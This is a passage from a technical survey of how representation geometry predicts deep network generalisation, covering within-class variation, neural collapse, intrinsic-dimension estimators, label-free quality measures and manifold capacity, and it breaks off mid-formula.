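Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer proposed that more variation within a class goes with better generalisation, the opposite of what we would expect if compact classes helped. The PGDL competition website lists an entry of theirs based on "intraclass clustering", a network's ability to distinguish natural subgroups that share a label. They tested the idea more thoroughly on their own networks.

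Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2021), in *Intraclass clustering*, used 528 networks: 192 ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, 192 trained on its 20 broader categories such as flowers, and 144 VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10. Most reached close to 100% training accuracy. The simplest of the four measures compares how much a unit n varies within class i and over the whole training set D:

c₃ = average over classes and selected units of σ(n, i)/σ(n, D)

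σ is the standard deviation of the unit's input before the ReLU, and the selected units are the 30 with the highest ratios for each class. In one example, the ratio was 2.47, so the unit varied more within a single class than over all the training images.

The table compares this measure with the best of four versions of magnitude-aware sharpness. The values are Ψ, the average rank correlation when one hyperparameter changes at a time.

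| Networks | Within-class variation (c₃) | Best sharpness measure |
|---|---|---|
| ResNets, 20 categories of CIFAR-100 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

Networks with more variation within classes generalised better for all eight hyperparameters. The comparison with sharpness measures probably favours Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer's measure, c₃, somewhat, because they included data augmentation, which the 2019 study had left out. c₃ ranked networks with and without augmentation perfectly, whereas the sharpness measures often failed. Excluding augmentation from the CIFAR-10 averages makes the advantage much smaller, with c₃ scoring 0.82 and the best sharpness measure 0.75.

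Another of their measures suggests why the variation may help. In a network trained only on the 20 broad categories, one unit gradually learned to separate rockets from other vehicles with the same label. Networks that separated such subgroups more clearly also generalised better.

These results do not directly contradict the case for compact clusters. A class made up of several tight subgroups has a large total spread, which k-variance accounts for but the Davies–Bouldin index does not. The choice of layer also matters. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer found that within-class variation tended to increase with depth but fell sharply at the penultimate layer, as the network gathered each class together for the final classification. Because the competition's score ignores direction, the results for the index alone do not show whether a lower index went with better or worse generalisation.

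The disagreement extends to blended images. Carbonnelle's doctoral thesis, *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022), includes a fifth measure, which tracks the network's confidence along a line between two training images in the same broad category. If its confidence in "flower" drops more between an orchid and a tulip than between two orchids, the network has probably separated the two kinds, and the thesis links this to better generalisation. Natekar and Sharma's measure would count the midpoint as an error if the drop was large enough. The main difference is that Carbonnelle's measure compares drops between subgroups with drops inside them, so a network that is unsure everywhere does not score higher for it.

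### Simpson's paradox in the competition data

In Simpson's paradox, a trend across a whole dataset reverses within each of its groups. The four invented networks used earlier to explain Kendall's τ are an example, because the measure tends to rise with the gap overall, but at each depth it falls as the gap grows.

Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found this pattern in the public SVHN task. They examined two properties of the weights. The average logarithm of the layers' spectral norms measures scale, and α describes the shape of the distribution of eigenvalues calculated from each weight matrix. A smaller α means more of the eigenvalues are very large.

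| Property | Within each depth | All depths together |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | Larger norm, higher test accuracy | Larger norm, lower test accuracy |
| α | Smaller α, higher test accuracy | Smaller α, lower test accuracy |

The trend for spectral norms was weak at one depth. Generalisation bounds imply that smaller norms are better, so the combined data seem to support the theory, while the data for individual depths contradict it. For α, which Martin and Mahoney favour, the data agree with the theory within each depth but not when combined. In the public CIFAR-10 task, neither trend reversed.

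They chose not to use the competition's score, and the paradox suggests a reason to be cautious about it. A measure can score well by being informative both among networks of the same depth and across depths, even if a higher value predicts better generalisation in one case and worse in the other. Someone using such a measure to choose between two networks would have to know whether the networks differ mainly in depth or in other settings.

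Martin and Mahoney also found that training accuracy was still related to test accuracy despite the stopping rule. In most of the CIFAR-10 groups, networks with slightly higher training accuracy had clearly lower test accuracy. Within one group, training accuracy explained 78% of the variation in test accuracy, and at one depth on SVHN it explained 83%. The averages over all groups were much lower, at 22% and 28%. A geometric measure could therefore get part of its score from small differences in how closely networks fit their training data.

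Their analysis covers two tasks and examines properties of weights, not representations. But depth also changes which layer is "third from last" and how far the classes have separated at that layer, so cluster measures could have the same problem.

### Neural collapse and NC1

Natekar and Sharma avoided the penultimate layer because its clusters might be tight whatever the gap. Papyan and colleagues had described an extreme form of this tightening in 2020, calling it neural collapse. It appears when training continues after the network has fitted its training set, and it has four parts:

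- **NC1:** the representations of each class shrink towards their mean.
- **NC2:** the class means become equally long and equally far apart, measured from the overall mean.
- **NC3:** the final layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- **NC4:** the network assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

With three classes, the means in NC2 form an equilateral triangle. With ten, the angle between any two means is about 96 degrees, the widest possible for ten equally spaced directions.

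NC1 is also the name of the quantity that measures the first part. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) defines it as

NC1 = tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C

C is the number of classes, Σ_W is the average covariance matrix within the classes, and Σ_B is the covariance matrix of the class means. The dagger marks the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix only in the directions where it is not zero, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

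For the cats and dogs, the class means differ only horizontally, with a variance of 9. The variance within each class in that direction is 2.5, so NC1 is (2.5/9)/2, or about 0.14. The vertical variance within each class is also 2.5, but NC1 excludes it because the class means do not differ vertically. The Davies–Bouldin index includes the variance in both directions. The two measures can differ greatly in a real network, since the means of ten classes differ along at most nine directions in a layer that may have 512.

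Networks approach full collapse to very different degrees. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) cites measurements from 2020 in which the ratio of within-class to between-class variance was about 0.0001 on MNIST but above 1 on a reduced version of ImageNet. The training method also matters, as the title of *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) indicates.

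### Whether collapse explains generalisation

One reason to expect collapse to help is that the nearest-mean rule will classify new images of a class correctly if they land near the same point as the training images. In support, Galanti, György and Hutter argued in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2022) that collapse carries over to new images of the training classes.

Theory provides some further support. Many models of neural collapse treat the representations as free variables that training can move anywhere. These models leave out the data distribution, so they cannot connect collapse with test error. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) analyses a simplified, very wide network that learns from data. When the network's training loss and gradient are both small, NC1 is small too, and under suitable conditions the test error also vanishes.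 This shows that collapse and good generalisation can occur together, but not that one causes the other.

Hui and colleagues distinguish collapse on the training images, which they attribute to optimisation, from collapse on new images, which would concern generalisation. They found collapse only on the training images. The two groups may disagree partly about what counts as collapse, because the spread of new images can fall during training yet stay well above zero.

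Complete collapse on new images is impossible for a network that makes mistakes. Suppose every new cat or dog lands exactly on one of the two training means, but 5% land on the wrong one. The within-to-between ratio is zero for the training images but about 0.23 for the new images, entirely because of the errors. Collapse on new images therefore partly reflects test accuracy. Measuring it also requires held-out images, so it is not a generalisation measure in the usual sense.

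Collapse on training images does qualify, but the evidence that it predicts the generalisation gap is weak. One important reason is that networks that memorise random labels can also collapse.

*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and Petzka, 2025), the study of delayed generalisation mentioned earlier, tested the role of collapse more directly by intervening on it. Collapse and flatness both appeared at about the time generalisation began, but networks generalised equally well whether the researchers encouraged collapse or prevented it.

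Han and colleagues also proved that collapse leads to relative flatness under standard assumptions, which could explain why the two appear together. Their evidence that collapse is not necessary is stronger than their evidence for flatness, which the results of Mason-Williams and colleagues contradict.

A smaller experiment in *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) also suppressed collapse, by adding a penalty when training one of two networks on CIFAR-10. The other was trained normally. In both networks, a geometric ratio calculated from the class scores tracked generalisation during training. This suggests that geometry can be informative without collapse, but following two networks over time is a much weaker test than ranking hundreds of finished ones.

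Suppressing collapse may even help a network handle data from other distributions. According to *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025), strong compression may remove features that the network needs for such data.

Whether variation within classes disappears depends on how one measures it, because a class cloud can become very small by one measure while its internal structure becomes more pronounced by another. *Topological Neural Collapse* reports on networks with six hidden layers trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In the last hidden layer, NC1 fell by a factor of 100 to 1,000 during training, while a topological measure of within-class variability rose from 0.01–0.11 to 0.26–0.72. The rank correlation between the two measures was about −0.9 on three of the data sets and −0.21 on the fourth.

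## The dimension of representations

The Davies–Bouldin index and NC1 measure how far a class spreads relative to the distance between classes, but two classes with the same total spread can differ in how many directions they spread in. Researchers count these directions in two main ways. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a cloud of representations locally, even if the cloud curves through the surrounding space. A linear dimension is the number of straight directions that carry substantial variance. The two can differ by a factor of ten on the same representations. Researchers have linked both low and high dimension to good accuracy.

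### The two-nearest-neighbour estimator

Facco, d’Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, estimate intrinsic dimension from each point's distances to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and its second nearest, r₂. The method relies on the fact that the volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to the radius to the power d. If the points are spread evenly at this scale, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂. The probability that it lies within r₂/μ of the centre is therefore μ^(−d). This gives the cumulative distribution of the ratio μ = r₂/r₁:

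F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d), so −log(1 − F(μ)) = d log μ

The density of the points cancels out, and d is the slope of a straight line. The estimator has four steps:

1. Find r₁ and r₂ for each of the N points and calculate μ.
2. Sort the ratios from smallest to largest, and set F to i/N for the i-th one.
3. Discard the largest 10%, which can distort the fit.
4. Plot −log(1 − F) against log μ and fit a line through the origin. Its slope is the estimate of d.

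The method worked well on artificial data with 2,500 points. Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 13.91 for a 14-dimensional cube with its opposite faces joined, and 2.01 for a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three dimensions. High dimensions are harder to estimate because the ratios are close to 1. In d dimensions the median ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 2 for a curve and 1.41 for a surface but only 1.035 in 20 dimensions.

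The estimate also depends on scale. Facco and colleagues added slight noise in 20 directions to points on a flat sheet. With a moderate number of points the estimate was 2, but it rose as they added more, because neighbours became so close that the noise affected the distances between them. They recommend repeating the calculation on smaller samples and looking for a range in which the estimate is stable. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) explains that stretching a cloud of points, by multiplying one coordinate by a large factor, can reduce its measured dimension to 1, although the cloud still needs as many coordinates as before.

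### Participation ratio and effective rank

The participation ratio is calculated from the eigenvalues λᵢ of the covariance matrix:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

It equals the number of directions if they all have the same variance, and approaches 1 if a single direction dominates. The effective rank uses the singular values σᵢ of the matrix whose rows are the representations:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σ σⱼ

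If the representations have a mean of zero, the singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. The cloud of four cats has eigenvalues of 4 and 1, so its participation ratio is 25/17, or about 1.47. Its singular values after subtracting the mean are in the ratio 2 to 1, so its effective rank is about 1.89. The participation ratio is lower because it squares the variances, which gives more weight to the largest.

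A curve in a space of 20 dimensions shows how far the linear and intrinsic dimensions can diverge:

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, …, cos 10θ, sin 10θ)

A single number, θ, specifies any point on this curve, so the curve's intrinsic dimension is 1. If θ is spread evenly around the circle, each coordinate has a variance of 0.5 and no two coordinates are correlated. All 20 eigenvalues are therefore 0.5, and the participation ratio is (20 × 0.5)² / (20 × 0.25) = 20. This is the highest possible value, because the curve bends so much that it varies equally in every direction.

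The participation ratio can also be the smaller of the two. A cloud with a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in each of 19 others has a participation ratio of about 1.4, but describing it fully takes 20 coordinates.

### The rise and fall across layers

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) applied the two-nearest-neighbour estimator to 14 networks pretrained on ImageNet: AlexNet, eight VGG networks and five ResNets. They used 500 images from each of seven classes and averaged the estimates across classes. In the VGG networks and ResNets, the dimension rose to between 100 and 120 about 20–40% of the way through the network, then fell to about ten at the output.

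The linear dimension, or the number of principal components needed to cover 90% of the variance, was about 200 in the last hidden layer of VGG-16, but the intrinsic dimension was only about 18. The linear dimension changed similarly across the layers of the trained and untrained networks, whereas the intrinsic dimension stayed nearly constant in the untrained one. Ansuini and colleagues concluded that training produces curved point clouds of low intrinsic dimension.

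They suggest that the initial rise comes from irrelevant features of the images, such as overall brightness, which spread the inputs out along a few directions. To test this, they added a large random brightness to each MNIST image, which lowered the measured dimension of the inputs from about 13 to 3. A network trained on these images still reached about 98% accuracy, and the dimension of its representations now rose in the early layers before falling. The same architecture had shown no initial rise on the original images.

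*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) proved that the true intrinsic dimension cannot rise in most networks. The proof applies to Lipschitz layers, which never increase the distance between two points by more than a fixed factor. Such a layer can flatten a surface into a curve but not the reverse. Most standard layers are Lipschitz, so the measured rise must have another cause. This is compatible with the brightness experiment, in which stretching hid dimensions that were already present.

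In vision networks and three language models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Schulte and Rügamer found that estimates of intrinsic dimension rose and fell with the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues. This entropy is the logarithm of a quantity much like the effective rank, so in practice the estimates may partly reflect linear dimension. They do not match it exactly, since Ansuini and colleagues found differences between the two in VGG-16. For language models, the true intrinsic dimension is uninformative. There are only finitely many prompts of a given length, so their representations are separate points with a dimension of zero.

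The usual estimators greatly underestimate the true dimension in high dimensions. A biased estimate can still predict accuracy, but a theorem about the true dimension does not necessarily explain why it does.

### Low dimension and high accuracy

Ansuini and colleagues also compared the 14 networks, using about 2,000 training images from all the ImageNet classes. The dimension of the last hidden layer ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet. Networks with a lower dimension were more accurate on test images. The correlation between dimension and top-5 performance had a magnitude of 0.94 across all the networks and 0.99 among the five ResNets. Top-5 performance counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the five highest scores.

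The correlation is strong, but the sample is small and uneven. AlexNet is much older and less accurate than ResNet-152, and the two differ in depth, width and many other respects. Any property that changed steadily as architectures improved would correlate with accuracy. The correlation is also with test accuracy rather than the generalisation gap, and the networks were not trained to a common loss. The result does not show whether dimension could distinguish between networks of one architecture trained with different settings, a test used in the 2019 study of forty measures.

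Ansuini and colleagues also trained a small network to memorise shuffled MNIST labels. The dimension of its representations grew considerably in the second half of the network, whereas with true labels it fell. Stephenson and colleagues found that dimension fell under memorisation, but this need not contradict the MNIST result, because they measured the images of each label separately and used a definition of dimension from the theory of manifold capacity. A high dimension in the last layers is therefore not a dependable sign of memorisation unless one specifies both the definition and the set of images.

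A rising dimension during training does not always mean overfitting. When Ansuini and colleagues tracked a VGG-16 network as it trained on CIFAR-10, the dimension of its last hidden layer fell at first and then slowly rose, without substantial overfitting.

### High dimension and high accuracy

*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) found the opposite relationship using a linear measure. The study covers 52 ImageNet-pretrained networks from 13 architecture families, with top-1 accuracies between 58.1% and 85.8%. Its "effective dimension" is the participation ratio, calculated from 2,000 images. Yadav defines total compression as log(d_L/d₁), where d₁ and d_L are the participation ratios at the first and last layers, so it is negative when the dimension is lower at the last layer than at the first.

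The table shows correlations with accuracy. The partial correlations control for network size. To calculate them, Yadav predicted both the measure and the accuracy from the logarithm of the parameter count, then correlated the residuals.

| Measure | Images used | Correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output effective dimension | CIFAR-10 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Output effective dimension | ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.67 |
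| Total compression | CIFAR-10 | −0.64 | −0.72 |
| Total compression | ImageNet | −0.65 | −0.71 |

The main figure of 0.75 comes from CIFAR-10 images, which these networks were not trained to classify. Yadav does not describe fitting new classifiers for them, so the accuracy used is probably still ImageNet accuracy. As with Ansuini and colleagues, the target is accuracy rather than the generalisation gap, and the networks differ in much more than their geometry. Controlling for parameter count does not remove differences in architecture or training method.

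The direction of the correlation between dimension and accuracy also changes between tasks. Yadav fine-tuned eight language encoders, such as BERT, to classify the sentiment of sentences. The encoders' output dimension had a correlation of −0.96 with accuracy, so encoders with a lower dimension tended to be more accurate. The least accurate encoder had a dimension of 4.43 and the most accurate 1.27. Four encoders trained on a three-class task showed the same pattern, with a correlation of −0.94.

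The number of classes may explain the reversal. If neural collapse is complete and the C classes are equally common, the representations vary only between class means, which spread equally in C − 1 directions. The participation ratio is then C − 1, which is 1 for two classes, 9 for ten and 999 for ImageNet. A network could approach this value from above or below. The sentiment encoders started above 1, and the better ones were closer to it. In 11 networks that Yadav trained on CIFAR-10, the dimension ranged from 1.9 to 4.2, all below 9, and tended to be higher in the more accurate networks.

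This explanation is untested, and it cannot account for all the results. One of Yadav's ResNet-18s had a dimension of 4.1 and an accuracy of 94.4% on CIFAR-10. Another, trained for a different experiment, had a dimension of 9.8 but an accuracy of only 86.8%.

Yadav also measured the geometry of 15 language models that generate text, including versions of GPT-2 and Qwen, on 2,000 news items, but not how well they classified the news. The reported correlation of 0.69 is between total compression and output effective dimension. Some correlation is expected because the formula for compression includes the output dimension. If a higher output dimension indicated a better model, OPT-125M, one of the smallest, would be the best of the 15. Its dimension was 40.7, compared with 28.4 for the much larger Phi-2.

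### Adding noise and removing components

Yadav tried to establish causation by changing the penultimate representations of three networks trained on CIFAR-10. Adding random noise increased the participation ratio and reduced accuracy. The table shows the effect of the strongest Gaussian noise.

| Network | Original dimension | Increase in dimension | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
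| ResNet-18 | 9.8 | 219 | −1.5 |
| ResNet-34 | 9.2 | 217 | −1.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 10.0 | 666 | −75.7 |

Across all three networks and all noise levels, the changes in dimension and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94. Three other types of noise gave similar correlations in ResNet-18. Yadav interprets this as evidence that the change in geometry causes the loss of accuracy.

But the noise also moves each image's representation at random, so some cross the decision boundary and the network loses information about their class. This would reduce accuracy even if the dimension had no effect of its own, so adding noise does not isolate the effect of geometry. A further problem is that a higher dimension went with worse accuracy here but with better accuracy among the 52 pretrained networks.

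A cleaner intervention would change the dimension without destroying information. For example, one can rescale the penultimate representations so that they have equal variance in every direction, then adjust the final weights to undo the change. If the layer has 512 units and every direction initially has some variance, the participation ratio rises to 512, while the class scores and accuracy stay the same. The participation ratio therefore cannot determine accuracy by itself, although it may still be a useful sign of how training went.

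In the reverse experiment, Yadav kept only the leading principal components. With nine components, accuracy changed by at most 0.15 points in any of the three networks. With eight, it dropped by 2 to 3 points. This matches the limit of nine for ten classes, so removing the ninth component probably merges some classes. The other directions are therefore unnecessary for classification, but removing them did not noticeably improve accuracy, so the experiment does not show that a lower dimension helps.

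### Why low dimension might help

A theoretical reason to prefer low dimension is that a finite sample covers a low-dimensional cloud more densely. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance one would have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into another. Between a sample of n points and the distribution they came from, it shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d) when d is above 2. For n = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, n^(−1/d) is about 0.11 at d = 5 and 0.58 at d = 20. Halving the distance takes 2^d times as many points, or 32 times as many at d = 5 and about a million times as many at d = 20.

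Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, turned this into a bound on a network's loss. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Replace each label by the best prediction that anyone could make from the representation at a given layer. The loss then varies smoothly as the representation moves.
2. If the loss changes at a rate of at most L, its averages over the sample and over the whole distribution differ by at most L times the Wasserstein distance.
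3. Use the dimension d of the representations to limit that distance.
4. Add terms for random variation and for the error introduced by replacing the labels.

With probability at least 1 − δ, this gives

loss on new data ≤ loss on the sample + L[C n^(−1/(d+ε)) + D√(log(2(K+1)/δ)/2n)] + M[2E‖Y − F*‖ + √(2 log(2(K+1)/δ)/n)]

C is a constant that depends on the distribution, D is the diameter of the cloud, and ε is any small positive number. K is the number of layers, Y is the label, F* is the best possible prediction, and M is the largest rate at which the loss changes with its target. The bound holds at every layer, so one can use the layer that gives the lowest value.

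The proof assumes that the cloud has a limited diameter, the loss is smooth with a bounded gradient, and the best possible prediction has a bounded loss. The output of the later layers and the best possible prediction must also change at a limited rate as the representation changes. The term with E‖Y − F*‖ does not shrink as n grows, and it is large if the representation leaves the correct class uncertain.

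The most important assumption is that the network is fixed before the sample is drawn, which rules out using its own training images as the sample. So Yu and colleagues estimate dimensions and distances from held-out images, and the conference abstract of *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* describes the bounded quantity as a gap from held-out loss. The bound therefore does not limit the usual generalisation gap.

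For a fixed network and held-out data, much simpler statistics give a better guarantee than the theorem. With 10,000 held-out images, there is a 95% probability that the true error is at most about 1.2 percentage points above the measured error, whatever the dimension. In the theorem's bound, the term n^(−1/d) is about 0.4 for the same number of images at d = 10, before it is multiplied by the constants. The theorem shows one way dimension can enter a bound, but not that dimension limits how well a network generalises.

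### Tests of the bound

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and measured the intrinsic dimension of the last layer separately for each class. Classes with a higher dimension had larger generalisation gaps. The main text defines the gap using the training set, but the appendix describes calculating it from validation and test losses, which both come from held-out images and should differ only by chance. Treating each class as a separate data point also mixes differences between networks with differences between classes. Some classes may be more varied and harder to recognise in every network.

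The correlation became stronger when the estimator used more neighbours, up to all 500 images available per class on CIFAR-10. An estimate that uses the whole class no longer measures local dimension, so the useful information may lie in the overall spread of the class, consistent with Schulte and Rügamer's findings.

Yu and colleagues did not have training losses for larger models, so they used test accuracy instead. Among ten ConvNeXt networks on ImageNet and twelve language models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, lower intrinsic dimension was associated with higher accuracy. This agrees with Ansuini and colleagues but contrasts with Yadav's result on ImageNet, although that study used the participation ratio and many more types of network.

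Forcing the dimension of a representation down does not necessarily reduce the generalisation gap. When Yu and colleagues narrowed one layer of a small network from 100 units to 10, the dimension of its representation fell, but the later layers became more sensitive to changes in that representation, and the gap did not shrink steadily. This is consistent with the theory, because the bound multiplies the dimension term by the sensitivity, so a rise in sensitivity can offset a fall in dimension.

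### The representation gap

Perera, Alves dos Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Gap*, studied how fast errors shrink with more training data. They define the representation gap as the average squared distance from a real data point to the nearest point the model can produce. For generative models, they derived

R ≈ J / n^(2/d)

where n is the number of training examples and J is a constant. The exponent is 2/d because the formula uses squared distances.

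Here d is the dimension of the data after accounting for the model's symmetries, not the dimension of a hidden layer. For data on the surface of a sphere, d is 2 and R falls as 1/n. If rotating the input around one axis never changes the model's output, only a point's position along that axis matters, so d drops to 1 and R falls as 1/n².

The derivation assumes that the data lie on a smooth surface and that the model can produce exactly its training examples and their symmetric copies. A diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, meets the second condition if it minimises its training objective perfectly and has the right symmetries. For supervised prediction, Perera and colleagues prove only an upper bound: the ordinary prediction error, measured as a squared distance, is at most a constant times R. This bound also requires the model to fit every training example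 and its output to change at a limited rate as its input changes.

In experiments with small networks and artificial shapes, R closely followed the predicted curve, sometimes with as few as 50 training points. The method also recovered known dimensions well, giving 4.93 for a five-dimensional cube. For real image sets, Perera and colleagues estimated dimensions of 13 for MNIST and 18 for CIFAR-10, but did not test whether these estimates predicted the errors of trained classifiers. At d = 18, doubling the data would reduce R by only about 7%.

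The theory may help explain why some data sets need more examples than others. It cannot rank networks with the same symmetries and training data, because they all have the same d. The representation gap is therefore not a generalisation measure in the sense of the 2019 study.

### Predictors that need no labels

Dimension can be measured without labels, which makes it attractive for self-supervised networks. These networks learn from unlabelled images, often by giving similar representations to two altered copies of the same image. A common failure is dimensional collapse, in which the representations vary in only a few directions, so low dimension in these networks is a warning sign. In the extreme case, a network that maps every image to the same point has no generalisation gap, but a linear probe trained on its representations can do no better than chance.

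In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) proposed the effective rank as a predictor of probe accuracy. They calculated the rank from the output of the projector, a set of extra layers that researchers discard after training, and trained the probes on the layer before the projector. They tested 110 ResNet-50 models, trained with five methods, on ImageNet and ten other data sets. Within each method, a higher rank generally went with better accuracy. Choosing training settings by rank gave results nearly as good as choosing them with labels.

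Garrido and colleagues describe a high rank as necessary but not sufficient for high accuracy. On a data set of car models, the best network trained with one of the methods did not have the highest rank. RankMe can help to tune a single method, but they advise against using it to compare networks trained with different methods, because factors other than rank also affect accuracy.

The other well-known predictor, α-ReQ, measures how quickly the eigenvalues fall. If the i-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−α), a small α means variance is spread over many directions. The table shows the participation ratio of a layer with 512 units whose eigenvalues follow this rule exactly.

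| α | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 282 |
| 1 | 28 |
| 2 | 2.5 |

Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues (2022) found in *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning*, a forerunner of α-ReQ, that networks with α close to 1 tended to do best on later tasks. This approach therefore favours a middle value, whereas RankMe always favours a higher rank. In their own comparison, Garrido and colleagues found that RankMe chose better settings on average. They also point out that collapsed representations violate the power-law assumption.

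The broadest comparison so far, *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026), tested seven measures on 260 vision models and six data sets. Intrinsic dimension, calculated with the two-nearest-neighbour method, was the most reliable predictor of accuracy, but the reliability of every measure depended on the type of architecture and the training objective. The study did not test RankMe in its original form, because public models usually come without a projector and RankMe had to be calculated before it.

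The apparent success of one measure also depended on the choice of probe. The condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest non-zero one, correlated with the accuracy of linear probes, but the correlation vanished when Arputharaj and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier instead. A high condition number makes the equations for a linear probe hard to solve accurately, even if the representation contains the necessary information.

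Researchers have also used label-free measures to follow training over time. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) tests such monitoring in self-supervised learning, and its title indicates that the signals can improve while the network gets worse. *Spectral Lens* (2026) uses the spectra of activations and gradients to follow the training of language models. Most of the direct evidence linking dimension to accuracy in language models comes from small sets of fine-tuned classifiers, such as those studied by Yadav and by Yu and colleagues.

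### Topological predictors

Topological predictors describe connections and holes instead of counting directions. Corneanu and colleagues (2020) and Ballester and colleagues (2022) treated a network's units as points, with two units close if their activations were strongly correlated across images. They then used persistent homology, which links the closest units first, gradually adds weaker links, and records when separate groups merge and when loops appear and fill in. Both teams used summaries of this record to predict the generalisation gap without a test set, and Ballester and colleagues reported results competitive with other methods on CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks. Like the 2018 margin predictor, this approach requires a regression fitted to other networks whose gaps are already known. It also describes relationships between units, so it does not directly test whether the shape of the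 clouds of images predicts generalisation.

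## How easily class manifolds can be separated

Manifold capacity combines the size and dimension of class clouds into a measure of how easily a linear classifier can separate them. The theory behind it developed from an older result about single points.

### Separating random points

Suppose P points lie in a space with N dimensions, and each gets one of two labels by the toss of a coin. A linear classifier succeeds if a flat boundary through the origin can put all the points with one label on one side and the rest on the other. In 1965 Thomas Cover calculated the probability that such a boundary exists:

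probability = [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N−1)] / 2^(P−1)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The probability does not depend on the positions of the points, as long as any N of them are linearly independent. For four points in a plane, the probability is (1 + 3)/8, or one half.

The probability that a separating boundary exists is exactly one half when P = 2N, and in high dimensions it drops sharply as P passes that value. In 100 dimensions, a boundary almost always exists for 150 points, half the time for 200, and less than 0.1% of the time for 250. A linear classifier can therefore separate about two random points per dimension.

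### From points to clouds

In *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017) replaced each point with a cloud of points that must all get the same label. The capacity α is the largest ratio P/N at which a linear classifier can usually separate randomly labelled clouds.

α is highest, at 2, when the clouds shrink to points. It is lowest when each cloud extends without limit in D directions. The boundary then has to run parallel to all those directions, which uses up D dimensions per cloud and leaves N − PD. P can therefore be at most about 2(N − PD), which gives α = 2/(1 + 2D). In 1,000 dimensions, a classifier could separate about 2,000 points but only about 95 unlimited ten-dimensional clouds.

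Real clouds fall between these extremes. For balls of radius R and dimension D, with centres at distance 1 from the origin and random orientations, Stephenson and colleagues give the formula

1/α = ∫ φ(t) (R√D − t)² dt / (1 + R²), integrated from −∞ to R√D

where φ is the standard normal density. When R√D is well above 1, this is close to a much simpler expression:

α ≈ (1 + R^−2)/D

For R = 1 and D = 10, the integral gives 0.18 and the simple version gives 0.20. The simple version fails for small balls. With R = 0.1 and the same D, the integral gives 1.25, but the simple version gives 10.1, far above the maximum of 2.

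Class manifolds are not balls, so one needs a suitable radius and dimension for an arbitrary shape. Chung and colleagues derived these from anchor points, which generalise the support vectors of a support vector machine. Support vectors are the training points that fix the position of the widest-margin boundary. For clouds, the vector w at right angles to the boundary is a weighted sum with at most one point from each cloud:

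w = Σ λᵢ yᵢ x̃ᵢ, with λᵢ ≥ 0

Here yᵢ is the label of cloud i, +1 or −1, and x̃ᵢ is its anchor point. The anchor point lies in the cloud or elsewhere in its convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains the cloud. It moves when the other clouds move or change labels, so each cloud has a distribution of anchor points. The spread of this distribution gives R, and the number of directions it covers gives D.

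The capacity of a general cloud is then close to that of a ball with the same R and D. For small clouds, D can be well below the dimension calculated from the covariance matrix. The theory assumes that N and P are large and that the clouds have random positions, orientations and labels.

### Removing dimensions until separation fails

In a trained network, the number of classes and the number of units in a layer are fixed. Researchers therefore keep the classes and reduce the number of dimensions. Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, describe the procedure:

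1. Project the representations onto n random directions, so that each becomes a list of n numbers.
2. Label each class +1 or −1 at random and check whether a flat boundary separates the two groups.
3. Repeat this many times and record the share of successes.
4. Search for the n at which the share passes 50%.

This value of n is the critical dimension, N_crit, and the manifold capacity is P/N_crit. A low N_crit means the classes stay separable even after the layer has lost most of its information. The procedure requires that a linear classifier can separate the classes in the full layer.

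### The GLUE formula

Repeated projections take a lot of computation. A newer version of the theory, called Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency (GLUE), calculates N_crit directly from the points. Chou, Kim and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations*. It also drops the assumption that the clouds are unrelated to each other. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, write the central result in a form equivalent to

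N_crit = average over t and y of max ‖projection of t onto cone(y₁s₁, …, y_P s_P)‖²

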